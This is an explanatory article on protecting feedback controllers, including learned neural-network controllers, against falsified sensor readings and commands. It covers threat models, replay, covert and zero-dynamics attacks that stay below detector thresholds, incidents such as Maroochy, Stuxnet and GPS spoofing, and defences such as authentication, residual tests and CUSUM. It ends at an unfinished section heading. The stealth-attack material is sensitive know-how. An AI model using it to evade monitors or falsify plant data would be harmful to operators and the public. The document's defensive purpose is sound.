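# Protecting learned controllers against false sensor readings and altered commands, and which protections carry over to AI agents

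## The control loop and where it can be falsified

A feedback controller holds a machine or process near a desired condition by measuring it, choosing an action based on the measurement, and repeating. Thermostats, autopilots and power station governors all work this way. The loop depends on the controller receiving the correct reading and the equipment receiving the correct command. Someone who can alter either one can change what the machine does without touching the controller. Control engineers have studied this problem for about two decades, mostly for controllers whose rules were written by people. The analysis is harder when the rules are learned from data. AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, have a related problem because their actions also depend on what they read.

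### A tank, a level sensor and a pump

In a simple example, a pump refills a water tank that drains through an outlet at the bottom, and the operator wants the water one metre deep. The tank, its water and its pipes form the plant, the physical system being controlled. The plant's state is what one must know now, besides future inputs, to predict how it will behave. For this tank, the depth is enough. A sensor measures the depth, and an estimator combines the readings with a model of the tank to estimate the true depth. The controller uses that estimate to choose a pump setting, and the pump, which is the actuator, carries it out. A channel is any single path that carries a measurement to the controller or a command from it.

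The usual mathematical description, which Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, also take as their starting point, moves forward in steps numbered k:

x[k+1] = Ax[k] + Bu[k] + w

y[k] = Cx[k] + v

Here x[k] is the state at step k and u[k] is the command. A describes how the state would change on its own, and B describes how strongly the command affects it. The term w is process noise, the disturbances the model leaves out, such as rain falling into the tank. In the second line, y[k] is the reading, C describes which parts of the state the sensors measure, and v is measurement noise, the random error in the sensors.

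Suppose the water in the tank loses a tenth of its depth every minute, and the pump at full power adds 20 centimetres in the same time. Then A is 0.9, B is 0.2 and, since the sensor measures depth directly, C is 1. At a depth of one metre, half power replaces what drains away. A reasonable rule for holding that depth therefore starts at half power, adds a tenth of full power for every 10 centimetres the water is below one metre, and subtracts a tenth for every 10 centimetres above it.

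In bigger plants x, u and y are lists of numbers, and A, B and C are matrices. For example, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) describes a ship's state with four numbers: latitude, longitude and the rate at which each is changing. The position reports contain only latitude and longitude, so C selects those two, and the estimator has to infer the velocities from successive positions. The estimator is a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from the current state, compares the prediction with the report that arrives, and corrects its estimate by an amount that depends on how noisy the model and the reports are. The gap between the report and the prediction is called the residual, and most tampering detection relies on it.

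### What changes when the controller is learned

The pump rule above is short enough to check by eye. A learned controller replaces some or all of it with a function fitted to data, usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights set during training.

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, is one way to get such a controller. At each step the program receives an observation (the level reading), picks an action (the pump setting) and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. For the tank, a designer might make the reward minus the squared distance from one metre, with a small deduction for electricity. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

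G = r[0] + γr[1] + γ²r[2] + …

where r[k] is the reward at step k and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. Training runs the policy many times, often in a simulator, and shifts the weights in whatever direction raises the average return.

A simulator tracks the true depth, so it can calculate the reward from it. In the field only the sensor's reading is available, and a policy with fixed weights no longer uses the reward at all. A high return in training is therefore evidence about how the policy performs on the simulator's readings, which were normally not falsified. A falsified channel can produce combinations that never came up in training, such as a falling level with the pump at full power and no leak, and the network will still output a pump setting for them.

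The other consequence is that an error in the reading has a less predictable effect on the command. Under the hand-written rule, a reading 30 centimetres too low raises the pump setting by 0.3 of full power at any depth, until the pump reaches its limit. A neural network has no such fixed ratio, so the same error might change nothing at one depth and switch the pump to full power at another. An engineer can only find out by testing the network or by proving a bound on its output.

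Learning can also be used in the sensing part of the loop. A camera watches a gauge on the side of the tank, a trained network converts the picture into a depth, and the ordinary rule computes the command from that depth. The control formula stays readable, but the measurement equation becomes less reliable. The network's error depends on glare, dirt and whatever else is in the frame, so treating it as random jitter of a known size is optimistic. Anyone who can alter what the camera sees can also falsify the depth reading.

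### Where false data can enter

An attacker can falsify the loop in four places.

The physical signal can be wrong before the sensor measures it. For example, someone could prop up the float in the tank or transmit a counterfeit radio signal to a satellite-navigation receiver. The sensor and everything behind it would still work properly.

An attacker can alter or forge the message carrying the reading on its way to the controller, or the command on its way to the actuator. The attacker can also make the actuator do something other than what the command specified, for instance by changing settings in the pump's drive electronics.

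Cryptographic authentication, which lets a receiver check who sent a message and that nobody changed it, helps protect messages and commands in transit. It doesn't help against a propped-up float, because the sensor signs the false depth just as it would a true one. Anand and colleagues also point out that cryptographic methods can add delays and rounding errors, which can make a control loop unstable.

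The equations represent tampering as a difference between what is sent over a channel and what is received. Anand and colleagues write ỹ[k] for the reading the controller receives and ũ[k] for the command the plant receives. Without an attack, these equal the values sent, y[k] and u[k]. Under false data injection, each equals the sent value plus a term the attacker chooses.

Suppose an attacker subtracts 30 centimetres from every depth reading in the tank. The controller turns the pump up, the water rises, and the loop settles with the true depth at 1.2 metres and the screen showing 0.9. An operator would conclude from the screen that the tank is slightly short of water. If the attacker instead leaves the readings alone and adds 0.3 of full power to every command, the water again settles at 1.2 metres, but the screen shows 1.2, so the plant's own sensor reveals the rise. An attacker who controls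 both channels can raise the water and falsify the readings to hide it.

### Documented incidents

The following accounts are evidence that people falsify these channels outside the laboratory, and of how this affects conventional equipment and its operators. None of the accounts describes a learned controller.

#### Maroochy Shire, 2000

The sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, had 142 pumping stations linked by radio to a central computer. Faults began in February 2000. Pumps did not run when they should have, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it. In *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, Abrams and Weiss trace the faults to Vitek Boden, a former site supervisor for the contractor that had installed the equipment. He drove around the district sending radio messages under the identities of real stations.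 CyOTE (2025), a programme at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, also reports false alarms and altered station settings.

The staff at first blamed installation errors. An investigator then found that the corrupt messages were labelled as coming from station 14. He inspected the real station 14, found nothing wrong with it, and renumbered it as 3, so any message still arriving under the number 14 had to be fake. The intruder switched to another number. By the time police stopped Boden's car on 23 April, about 800,000 litres of raw sewage had run into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Boden received a two-year sentence.

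*A systems and control perspective of CPS security* (Dibaji, Pirani and colleagues, 2019), a survey of attacks on machines under computer control, gives larger figures (150 stations and a million litres) and classes the case as an attack on actuators. The case study is the better source for the numbers because it draws on the court record. The classification also looks too narrow. MITRE's *Maroochy Water Breach* lists both the pumping stations and the central computer as recipients of false data, and the suppressed alarms mattered because they misled the people at the centre. The stations used conventional equipment that took instructions to start and stop pumps.

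#### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software aimed at the centrifuges that enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attack routines in it. One raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges by interfering with their protection system, and a later, simpler one changed the speed of their rotors. In the pressure attack, the malicious code sat inside the industrial controller, between the legitimate control program and the electrical inputs and outputs. The malicious code controlled whether the legitimate program ran, and the legitimate program had no direct connection to the real sensors and valves.

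The readings were false as well. According to Dibaji and colleagues, the attackers recorded measurements while the plant was running steadily, then replayed them to the monitoring stations while sending harmful commands to the equipment. In the tank, this would be like freezing the reading at one metre and running the pump at full speed. The screen would show a perfect level while the water rose past 1.5 metres within seven minutes.

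The extent of Stuxnet's damage is less certain than retellings suggest. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, over a tenth of the peak number installed. The normal motor frequency written into the code, 1,064 hertz, matched that of the Iranian machines almost exactly. But this type of centrifuge often broke anyway, at rates of up to ten per cent a year, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the makes of motor drive that the code searched for. They called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation and left the question open. Langner also considers the outcome unclear, because no outsider knows how many controllers the software infected. The infected controllers ran conventional programmed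 logic.

#### False satellite positions at sea

Both of those attackers needed detailed knowledge of one installation, but spoofing satellite navigation requires much less because it works on the physical signal. A transmitter broadcasts counterfeit signals stronger than the genuine ones, and every receiver in range computes a false position. Civilian GPS signals generally carry no encryption or authentication that would expose the fake.

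Raymaker and colleagues measured how common this is among ships. Large vessels continually broadcast their GPS-derived position, and the study covered broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. The Kalman filter described earlier flagged any report more than 5 kilometres from the predicted position, and further checks caught ships that appeared to be on land or moving faster than 60 knots. The researchers then looked for places where many ships showed these anomalies at once, which rules out most cases of faulty transponders or captains falsifying their own position. They found 31 hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. Outside reports or known conflicts corroborate 13 of the 22. The only evidence for the other nine is the pattern of anomalies, and the data include only the positions ships reported, with no independent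 record of where they were.

One hotspot was in the Red Sea near Port Sudan, where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025 and stayed stuck for more than five weeks. In January, ships there had already shown false straight-line tracks at the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place, as the Antonia's false track. The match is strong evidence that the ship's receiver was getting false signals, but weaker evidence that those signals caused the grounding. According to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, the shipping company has not publicly confirmed the cause.

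Many of the affected ships were probably not targets. In the eastern Mediterranean, dozens of them appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan, in bursts that coincided with escalations in the Gaza war. Raymaker and colleagues attribute this to air-defence systems trying to mislead drones. A controller can therefore receive false sensor readings even when no one is targeting it or its owner.

The official count for the waters around Arabia is more recent but cruder. UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), the British office that collects such reports, had received 618 reports of satellite-navigation interference from ships in 2026 by 28 August, 24 of them in the previous 30 days (UKMTO, *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview*, 2026). Reporting is voluntary, and the count does not separate spoofing from jamming, which drowns out the genuine signal without replacing it with a false one.

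#### False satellite positions in the air

The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) found that reported spoofing incidents affecting airlines rose 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while reported jamming incidents rose 67 per cent. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to landing, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which relays an article in *Aviation Week*.

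The number of reports can rise simply because crews have learned to file them, so data recorded automatically on board are a useful check. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives a provisional rate of 57.1 GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights for 2025, up 43 per cent from 39.9 in 2023, with nearly all of the increase in 2024. These figures count lost signals, not false ones, so they support the view that interference really grew but do not confirm that spoofing nearly tripled.

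Spoofing is the more dangerous of the two because crews may not notice it at once. A lost signal usually triggers an immediate warning, but a false position can pass into other systems without one. The terrain warning system, for example, compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground. If the position is false, it may issue a pull-up warning over flat country or give no warning near a mountain. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA also found that receivers exposed to interference took more than half an hour to recover in a significant number of cases.

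Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, writes for EASA that the aircraft remains fully controllable throughout. Crews compare the satellite position with other navigation sources, ask air traffic control, and revert to conventional procedures, which greatly increases their workload. A learned policy that takes the satellite position as an input does not make this comparison unless its designers trained it to or built the check into the surrounding system.

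## Describing the attacker

Suppose a monitor on the tank predicts the depth from the pump commands and compares it with the sensor reading. If an attacker subtracts 30 centimetres from every reading, the monitor detects the attack because the predicted depth is greater than the reading. It does not detect an attacker who falsifies both the commands and the readings so that they agree. The operator therefore has to decide which attacker to plan for before choosing a defence. Engineers call the written description of that attacker a threat model.

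### What the attacker knows, reads and alters

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes an attacker by what it knows about the system beforehand, which channels it can read, and which it can alter. The attacker's knowledge covers the plant, the controller and the detector, and may be only approximate. Reading channels without altering them cannot disturb the plant. In the paper, the attacker aims to push the state out of a safe region, under the constraint that the detector stays below its alarm threshold. An attack that meets this constraint is stealthy.

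A threat model for the tank could assume that the attacker knows the tank's equations, the pump rule and the alarm threshold, and can read both channels. The attacker can alter the level reading by any amount but cannot alter the pump command, and wants to get the water above 1.5 metres without triggering an alarm. Under this model, the operator can treat the pump commands as trustworthy evidence but cannot count on the threshold staying secret. The limit on what the attacker can alter is called the attack budget, which here is one channel. Research on training neural-network policies usually limits the size of each change instead.

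An adaptive attacker knows the defence and chooses the attack to suit it. For example, an attacker who knows a detector's threshold can choose a change that stays just under it. If a detector catches every attack in a fixed collection, this is evidence only that it works against attackers who did not take it into account.

Two matrices, E and F, record which channels the attacker's added terms can reach:

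ũ[k] = u[k] + Ea[k]

ỹ[k] = y[k] + Fb[k]

Here a[k] is the change to the commands and b[k] is the change to the readings. E and F contain only ones and zeros, and a one on the diagonal marks a channel the attacker controls. If a plant has three sensors and the attacker controls the second, the only one in F is its second diagonal entry, and the other two readings arrive unchanged whatever b[k] contains.

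With a learned controller, the attacker may also know details such as the trained network's weights, and may also alter the training data. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) concerns controllers that engineers compute directly from recorded data. An attacker who changes the recorded plant states can make the resulting controller destabilise the plant, even without knowing the method used to compute the controller. Checks on the live sensor and command channels would not detect this attack, because every message on them would be genuine.

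### The published classes of attack

Most published attacks fall into a few classes, which differ in what they demand of the attacker.

| Attack | Must know | Must read | Must alter | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Nothing | Nothing | Any channel, by blocking it | Readings or commands stop arriving, so the loop runs on old values. |
| Constant bias | How the loop and the detector settle under a steady error | Nothing | Some readings, commands or both | A steady error holds the plant away from its target. |
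| Replay | Nothing, if it covers every sensor | The channels it will replay | The same channels | Old, normal readings hide what is happening to the plant. |
| False data injection in general | Anything from nothing to the full model, depending on how well it must hide | Depends on the attack | Some readings, commands or both | The controller or the actuator acts on values the attacker chose. |
| Zero-dynamics | The plant's exact equations | Nothing | The commands | The plant moves away from normal while the effects cancel out at the sensors. |
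| Covert | The plant, controller and detector | All readings and commands | All readings and commands | The attacker steers the plant and removes the effect from the readings. |

Teixeira and colleagues tried four of these on a laboratory plant with two pumps, four tanks and two level sensors, controlled over a wireless network. In the denial-of-service test, each sensor message had a 90 per cent chance of being lost. The residual rose but stayed below the threshold. The water levels hardly changed because the plant was already holding them constant, so the last readings received were still roughly right. Operators can easily notice missing messages but may blame a poor network.

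The other three attacks did harm. In the replay test, the attacker drained an upper tank through its tap while repeating old readings from one sensor, and kept repeating them until the plant had recovered. The tank emptied without an alarm. A gradually introduced bias on one pump command and one sensor made a tank overflow after about two and a half minutes, also without an alarm. The zero-dynamics attack emptied a tank in about 25 seconds. The alarm went off only afterwards, when a pump reached its limit and the attacker's equations no longer matched the plant. Teixeira and colleagues chose the alarm threshold for illustration, so the tests show that these attacks work on physical equipment but not how often a carefully tuned detector would miss them.

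### Real conditions, truthfully reported

An attacker can also leave every message alone and change the plant itself. Someone with a hose could raise the water to 1.2 metres, and the sensor would correctly report 1.2. This differs from propping up the float, which makes the reading false. Teixeira and colleagues represent physical interference by adding a term to the state equation:

x[k+1] = Ax[k] + Bũ[k] + w + Gf[k]

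Here f[k] is the interference and G describes which parts of the state it affects. Engineers model faults such as leaks with the same term. A detector may therefore register that something is wrong with the plant, but sabotage and faults cannot be distinguished from the residual alone. Authentication does not help either, nor does comparing the sensors, since they all agree.

The controller then does what its designers intended for those conditions, which may be what the attacker wants. For example, enough water from the hose makes the pump rule switch the pump off. With a learned policy, the attacker can also look for real conditions that training never covered, where the policy may respond poorly even though every reading is true.

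### Worst damage and fewest channels

A threat model says what an attacker can do, and the defender next needs to know how much it matters. Anand and colleagues organise the research around two measures. The impact measure is the worst damage an attacker can cause while staying unnoticed:

I = max J, subject to D(r) ≤ τ

J is the quantity the operator wants to keep small, such as the distance from the target level. D(r) is the score the detector computes from the residual r, and τ is the threshold. The maximum runs over every attack the threat model allows.

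In the tank example, suppose the detector predicts the depth from the pump commands alone, there is no noise, and the alarm sounds when the reading is more than 6 centimetres from the prediction. An attacker who controls only the reading can shift it by at most 6 centimetres without setting off the alarm, which under the pump rule moves the true depth by at most 4. Doubling the threshold doubles both limits, while lowering it causes more false alarms in a real, noisy plant. If the attacker also controls the pump command, the detector no longer limits the change in depth, and the water can rise to two metres, the level the pump sustains at full power.

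An attacker can do a lot of damage where the operator has no sensor. In an example from Anand and colleagues with seven connected reservoirs, the operator measures the first but cares about the sixth. Nine tenths of the pumped water goes to a reservoir without a sensor, which feeds the sixth. A false pump command caused a significant error in the sixth while the detector on the first stayed below its threshold.

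The resource measure is the fewest channels an attacker must control to tamper with a particular channel j and stay unnoticed:

S[j] = min (number of altered channels), subject to D(r) ≤ τ and a change of at least ε on channel j

Anand and colleagues give the example of an electric motor that reports its speed and torque. The motor can produce only so much torque at any given speed, so a false speed reading may not fit the reported torque, in which case the attacker has to falsify the torque reading too. To hide an attack on the tank's pump, the attacker has to control two channels, the pump command and the level reading, or three if the tank had a second level sensor.

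### Which generator to protect first

Anand and colleagues apply the resource measure to a standard test model of a power network with five generators and 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. The operator measures the voltage angle, the timing of the alternating voltage relative to a common reference, at some of the buses. The attacker can tamper with generators and with the electricity demand at four buses. Hiding an attack completely takes at least 2 channels for generator 2, 4 for generators 1 and 4, 5 for generator 3, and 6 for generator 5. Anand and colleagues therefore rate the likelihood of attack as high for generator 2, medium for generators 1 and 4, and low for generators 3 and 5.

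*Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (Milošević, Teixeira and colleagues, 2018) counts the sensors and actuators an attacker needs for an undetectable attack, including the actuator under attack. Its figures have also been described as counts of additional actuators. In its power network example, an attacker who controls generator 2 needs only one more channel. Generator 2 affects the rest of the network through bus 2, where the attacker can also change the demand and cancel the effect. The change in demand is real, so the sensors report it truthfully and don't reveal the false command to the generator.

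A defender would start with generator 2, either by securing its command channel or by measuring the generator itself. Milošević and colleagues tried adding one sensor to measure its rotor's angle or speed. When the attacker could not falsify the sensor's readings, the count rose by at least three in every network configuration they tested. An unprotected sensor raised it by one, the most such a sensor can add. Extra actuators never raise the count and may lower it, because they give the attacker more ways to cancel an effect.

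The defender would repeat the calculation for other configurations. Generator 3 looks safe in normal operation, but its count drops to 2 when it and its bus disconnect from the main grid to run as a separate small network. The time needed to compute the exact count also grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Milošević and colleagues therefore propose a second index based only on which parts of the network connect to which, and they computed it in under a hundredth of a second. A low value means the generator is vulnerable in every configuration, but a high value is weaker evidence of safety. Generator 3 scores 6 on this index, yet an attacker still needs only two channels to compromise it in the separated network.

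The step from counts to likelihoods is the weakest part of the example. It treats all channels as equally hard to reach, although two channels behind the same password may be easier to reach than one on an isolated cable. The counts are also for attacks that leave no trace at all, and an attacker who only needs to stay just below the detection threshold may need fewer channels. The counts don't measure damage either, so a defender should also compute the impact of each attack and first protect against those that need few channels and do great harm.

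### Where the usual assumptions fail

Much of this research assumes that the attacker knows the plant, controller and detector exactly. Anand and colleagues justify this as a worst case for testing defences. Real attackers often know less, and small errors can expose them. Milošević and colleagues simulated two automated vehicles keeping a set distance, with an attacker who controlled the command to the first and the position report from the second. When the attacker believed a coefficient was 0.11 and it was really 0.10, the false reports no longer matched what the operator expected. An attacker who kept reporting the old position needed no coefficients and caused no mismatch. When the operator slightly altered the second vehicle's command, the repeated position reports no longer matched what the operator expected, but false reports from an attacker with the exact model still did.

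Keeping the model secret is not reliable protection, because an attacker who can read channels can often learn it. *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) distinguishes attackers who only record normal operation from those who inject test signals. Recording is hard to notice but slow, especially if the plant rarely leaves its steady state, while test signals are faster but cause abnormal behaviour. In *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (2026), the attacker has access to both channels but starts with no model, learns how the loop behaves from intercepted data, and then steers the plant while staying within the detector's limits. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power distribution followed a similar order. According to Dibaji and colleagues, the intruders first stole data and studied the system,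 then sent false commands, and finally overwrote software in substations so that operators could not work the breakers remotely. A threat model should therefore assume that a long-term eavesdropper knows a lot about the system, even if the operator has published nothing.

The operator's own model of the plant may also be inexact. Anand and colleagues point out that the operator can then mistake an attack for modelling error. The worst damage an attack can do depends on which version of the plant is the true one, and the operator has to plan for an average, a bad case or the worst case. Engineers often use learned controllers because they lack an accurate model, so this situation is likely to be common with such controllers.

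Another common assumption is that the attacker picks a set of channels and keeps to it. Suppose a plant has five sensors and the attacker falsifies one at a time, moving to the next each minute. After five minutes every sensor has given a false reading, although four were correct at any moment, and a method that searches those five minutes for a consistently correct sensor finds none. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) instead limits how many sensors are false at each step, whichever they are. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) lets the set change but requires enough sensors to have been free of attack throughout a recent window. The counts for the power network already include any channel the attacker uses even once, so a defender should compare them with the total number of channels an attacker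 could reach during the attack, not the number at one moment.

Anand and colleagues also assume, for most of their review, that the attacker alters sensors or actuators but not both. The wiring sometimes justifies this. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter* gives the example of a drone whose autopilot is wired directly to its sensors, while a remote control centre receives readings by radio. Someone who breaks into the radio link could mislead the centre about the drone's position without misleading the autopilot. But the Stuxnet and Maroochy attacks each falsified both sensor readings and commands. An attacker with both kinds of access and an exact model of the system can carry out a covert attack. In the linear equations, the damage such an attack can do while staying hidden has no upper limit. The defender then needs at least one channel the attacker can't reach, or a way to keep the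 attacker's model inaccurate.

A learned controller also breaks the assumption that the whole loop is linear. The count for a completely hidden attack still holds if the plant itself is linear, because any controller sends the same commands if the attack doesn't change its readings. If the attack does change the readings, the worst damage depends on how the controller responds. Anand and colleagues list nonlinear systems and controllers built from data among the field's open problems. An engineer can still search for damaging attacks that raise no alarm. The worst one found proves that at least that much damage is possible, but a worse one may exist.

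## Detecting falsified signals

Authentication checks who sent a reading, while a residual test checks whether the reading fits what the plant was doing a moment earlier, so they catch different attackers. If an attacker props up the float in a tank, the false reading still passes any authentication, but it may be inconsistent with the pump commands.

### Signed messages

A sensor signs a message by computing a short tag from the message and a secret key. The receiver checks the tag, and anyone who changes the message without the key has to guess a new one. An attacker could still record a signed message and send it again later, so the signed part also needs a counter or a time stamp. If the tag and the counter or time stamp are valid, the controller can conclude that someone holding the key sent the message recently and that nobody changed it on the way. At Maroochy, an outsider imitated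 pumping stations by radio. Signing would have stopped him unless he had also obtained a station's key.

Many plants still lack this protection. In February 2026 CISA, the United States' cybersecurity agency, published guidance on the problem. MeriTalk reports that the agency found many operators using old industrial protocols without basic authentication, although secure versions have existed for over two decades. Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) attributes the uneven adoption of secure versions to their cost, complexity and operational risk for operators. Operators can spend less by keeping the old devices and adding a gateway that authenticates their traffic. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, this leaves communications beyond the gateway's coverage unprotected. On the tank, the unprotected part could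 be the cable between the gateway and the level sensor.

As with the propped-up float, a signature cannot show whether someone has manipulated what the sensor measures. *Quickest Bayesian and non-Bayesian detection of false data injection attack* (Gupta, Sikdar and Chattopadhyay, 2020) gives the example of someone placing a cooler near a temperature sensor, which then signs a correct measurement of chilled air. A satellite-navigation receiver has the same weakness because it measures a radio signal that anyone nearby can imitate, so authentication has to start at the satellite.

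### Authenticated satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver needs a data message from each satellite giving its orbit and clock, and the time the signal took to arrive. The receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance, and uses the distances to four satellites to calculate its position and clock error. A forger can falsify the message, the arrival time or both. Delaying a signal by one microsecond adds 300 metres to the measured distance.

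Galileo, the European Union's satellite-navigation system, now authenticates its data message through a service called OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication). *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The satellite broadcasts a tag with its message and later reveals the key used to compute the tag. The receiver stores the message and tag, then checks the tag when the key arrives. A forger cannot compute a valid tag in time because the key is still secret. The receiver can trace each key back through a chain of one-way calculations to a root key, which it verifies with a long-term public key.

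*OSNMA definition, status and future developments* (Simon, 2026) gives the tag length as 40 bits, so a random guess succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Simon also lists clock synchronisation among the receiver's duties. Anyone can compute valid tags once a key is public, so the receiver needs an independent estimate of the time to check that a tag arrived before its key was released.

The European Commission declared OSNMA operational on 24 July 2025. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a tachograph, the device that records driving times, with OSNMA built in. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that receivers in outdoor trials in Norway distinguished authentic messages from modified ones. But the Service Centre states that OSNMA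 does not prevent spoofing.

Authenticating a satellite navigation message does not verify its arrival time, which the receiver uses to compute its position. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) describes attackers who retransmit a genuine message, including its authentication tag, with altered timing. The message passes the check, and the receiver computes a false position. Passing therefore shows that the orbit and clock data are genuine, but not that the position is correct, which a navigator or a learned policy also needs to know.

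A second service, the Signal Authentication Service (SAS), is meant to close this gap. The satellite encrypts the rapid code that receivers use to measure travel time, so a forger cannot generate it in advance. The receiver downloads scrambled copies of short stretches of the code beforehand and records the radio signal when those stretches are due. When OSNMA reveals the next key, the receiver unscrambles the copies and looks for a match in the recording. On 16 September 2026, receivers in Norway and the Netherlands computed the first positions from these signals, using five satellites over two hours. According to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026), validation of the service is expected in 2027, before it becomes operational.

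An attacker could still try meaconing against SAS, which means capturing genuine signals and rebroadcasting them. Because nobody can predict the encrypted code, a simple rebroadcast can only delay a signal, but a delay is enough to shift the position a receiver calculates. Galan-Figueras and colleagues do not cover advanced versions of this attack, but they note that unusual signal power and leftover traces of the true signal can help reveal them.

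A failed authentication check is also ambiguous, because jamming can cause one without any spoofing. Researchers at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded real jamming in eastern Estonia, and RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reproduces their summary. The receiver never lost the signals completely, but authentication failed for some satellites that nobody was spoofing. If a controller treated every failure as proof of forgery, anyone with a jammer could trigger its response to spoofing.

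The delay in SAS is also a problem for control. SAS takes at least 10 seconds to confirm a measurement and, in the version Galan-Figueras and colleagues describe, gives one confirmation every 30 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in 10 seconds. A controller that steers several times a second has to act on unconfirmed positions between confirmations, so it needs a faster way to check them.

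### Predict, subtract, compare

A residual test can run at every step. Anand and colleagues write it as two equations:

r[k] = ỹ[k] − Cx̂[k]

x̂[k+1] = Ax̂[k] + Bu[k] + Kr[k]

Here x̂[k] is the estimated state and ỹ[k] is the reading received. The detector predicts the reading from the estimate, subtracts the prediction from ỹ[k] to get the residual r[k], and compares the residual with a threshold. K sets how far each residual corrects the estimate.

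In the tank example, readings arrive once a minute, the estimated depth is one metre and the pump runs at half power. The model predicts a depth of 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, which is again one metre. If the next reading is 0.97, the residual is minus 3 centimetres. With K at 0.4, the detector lowers its following estimate by 1.2 centimetres. If the residual has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres in normal operation, and the alarm sounds when it is more than three standard deviations, or 6 centimetres, from zero, this residual does not trigger the alarm. An attacker who suddenly subtracts 30 centimetres from the reading triggers it at once.

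The equations contain the command but not the rule that produced it, so the same detector works whether a short formula or a neural network chose the pump setting, as long as the engineer has a model of the plant. If the designers used learning because they had no such model, they must fit one to data, and its errors will appear in the residual. If a trained network reads the depth from a camera, a fixed threshold can also be too strict in one light and too loose in another.

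With several sensors, the chi-squared test combines their residuals into one score:

D = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

The matrix Σ describes how much each residual normally varies and how the residuals vary together. For a single sensor, D is the squared residual divided by its variance, so a threshold of 9 corresponds to a residual of three standard deviations. If there is no attack and the noise follows a bell curve, D has a chi-squared distribution, so the engineer can look up the threshold for any acceptable rate of false alarms.

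The off-diagonal entries of Σ make D sensitive to disagreement between sensors. Suppose the tank has two level sensors. Errors in the prediction affect both residuals, so they tend to rise and fall together, say with a correlation of 0.5. D is then 5.3 if both readings are two standard deviations too high, but 16 if one is two too high and the other two too low. The threshold for one false alarm in 370 samples is 11.8, so the disagreement triggers the alarm, although neither reading would have done so alone. D does not show which reading is false.

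### How long a small error goes unnoticed

A test that checks one sample at a time is slow to detect small, steady errors. If the residual is measured in standard deviations, normal noise goes above 3 with probability 0.00135 and below −3 equally often. A three-sigma alarm therefore fires falsely once in about 370 samples, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* calculates. In the tank, that is a false alarm every six hours.

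If an attacker shifts the residual by one standard deviation, the upper limit is two standard deviations from the new average, and each sample has a 2.3 per cent chance of exceeding it. Detection takes 44 samples on average, and about one such shift in ten is still undetected after 100 samples.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up evidence over time. It keeps a running total S⁺ for positive errors and another, S⁻, for negative ones. The rule for S⁺ is

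S⁺[k+1] = max(0, S⁺[k] + r[k] − b)

The rule for S⁻ is the same, except that the residual is subtracted instead of added.

The allowance b is subtracted from each total at every step, so ordinary noise rarely builds up. The alarm sounds when either total exceeds the threshold τ. (Anand and colleagues write this condition with the smaller of the two totals, which looks like a slip because a steady positive error keeps S⁻ near zero. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives each total its own limit.) With b at 0.5 and τ at 5, a shift of one standard deviation adds a net 0.5 per sample on average, so the total reaches the threshold after about ten samples.

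JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives the average number of samples before an alarm for both tests:

| Shift in the residual, in standard deviations | Three-sigma alarm | Cumulative sum (b = 0.5, τ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

The cumulative sum detects every shift in the table faster than the three-sigma alarm and gives fewer false alarms. It loses its speed advantage for large errors. A shift of four standard deviations usually triggers the three-sigma alarm on the first sample, while the cumulative sum usually needs two. The engineer has to choose which shift to tune the cumulative sum for. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, an allowance of half that shift gives the fastest detection for a given rate of false alarms.

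All these averages assume independent, normally distributed residuals with a known variance. They also assume that the shift in the residual is as large as the false data that caused it, which is often untrue.

### How an estimator absorbs a bias

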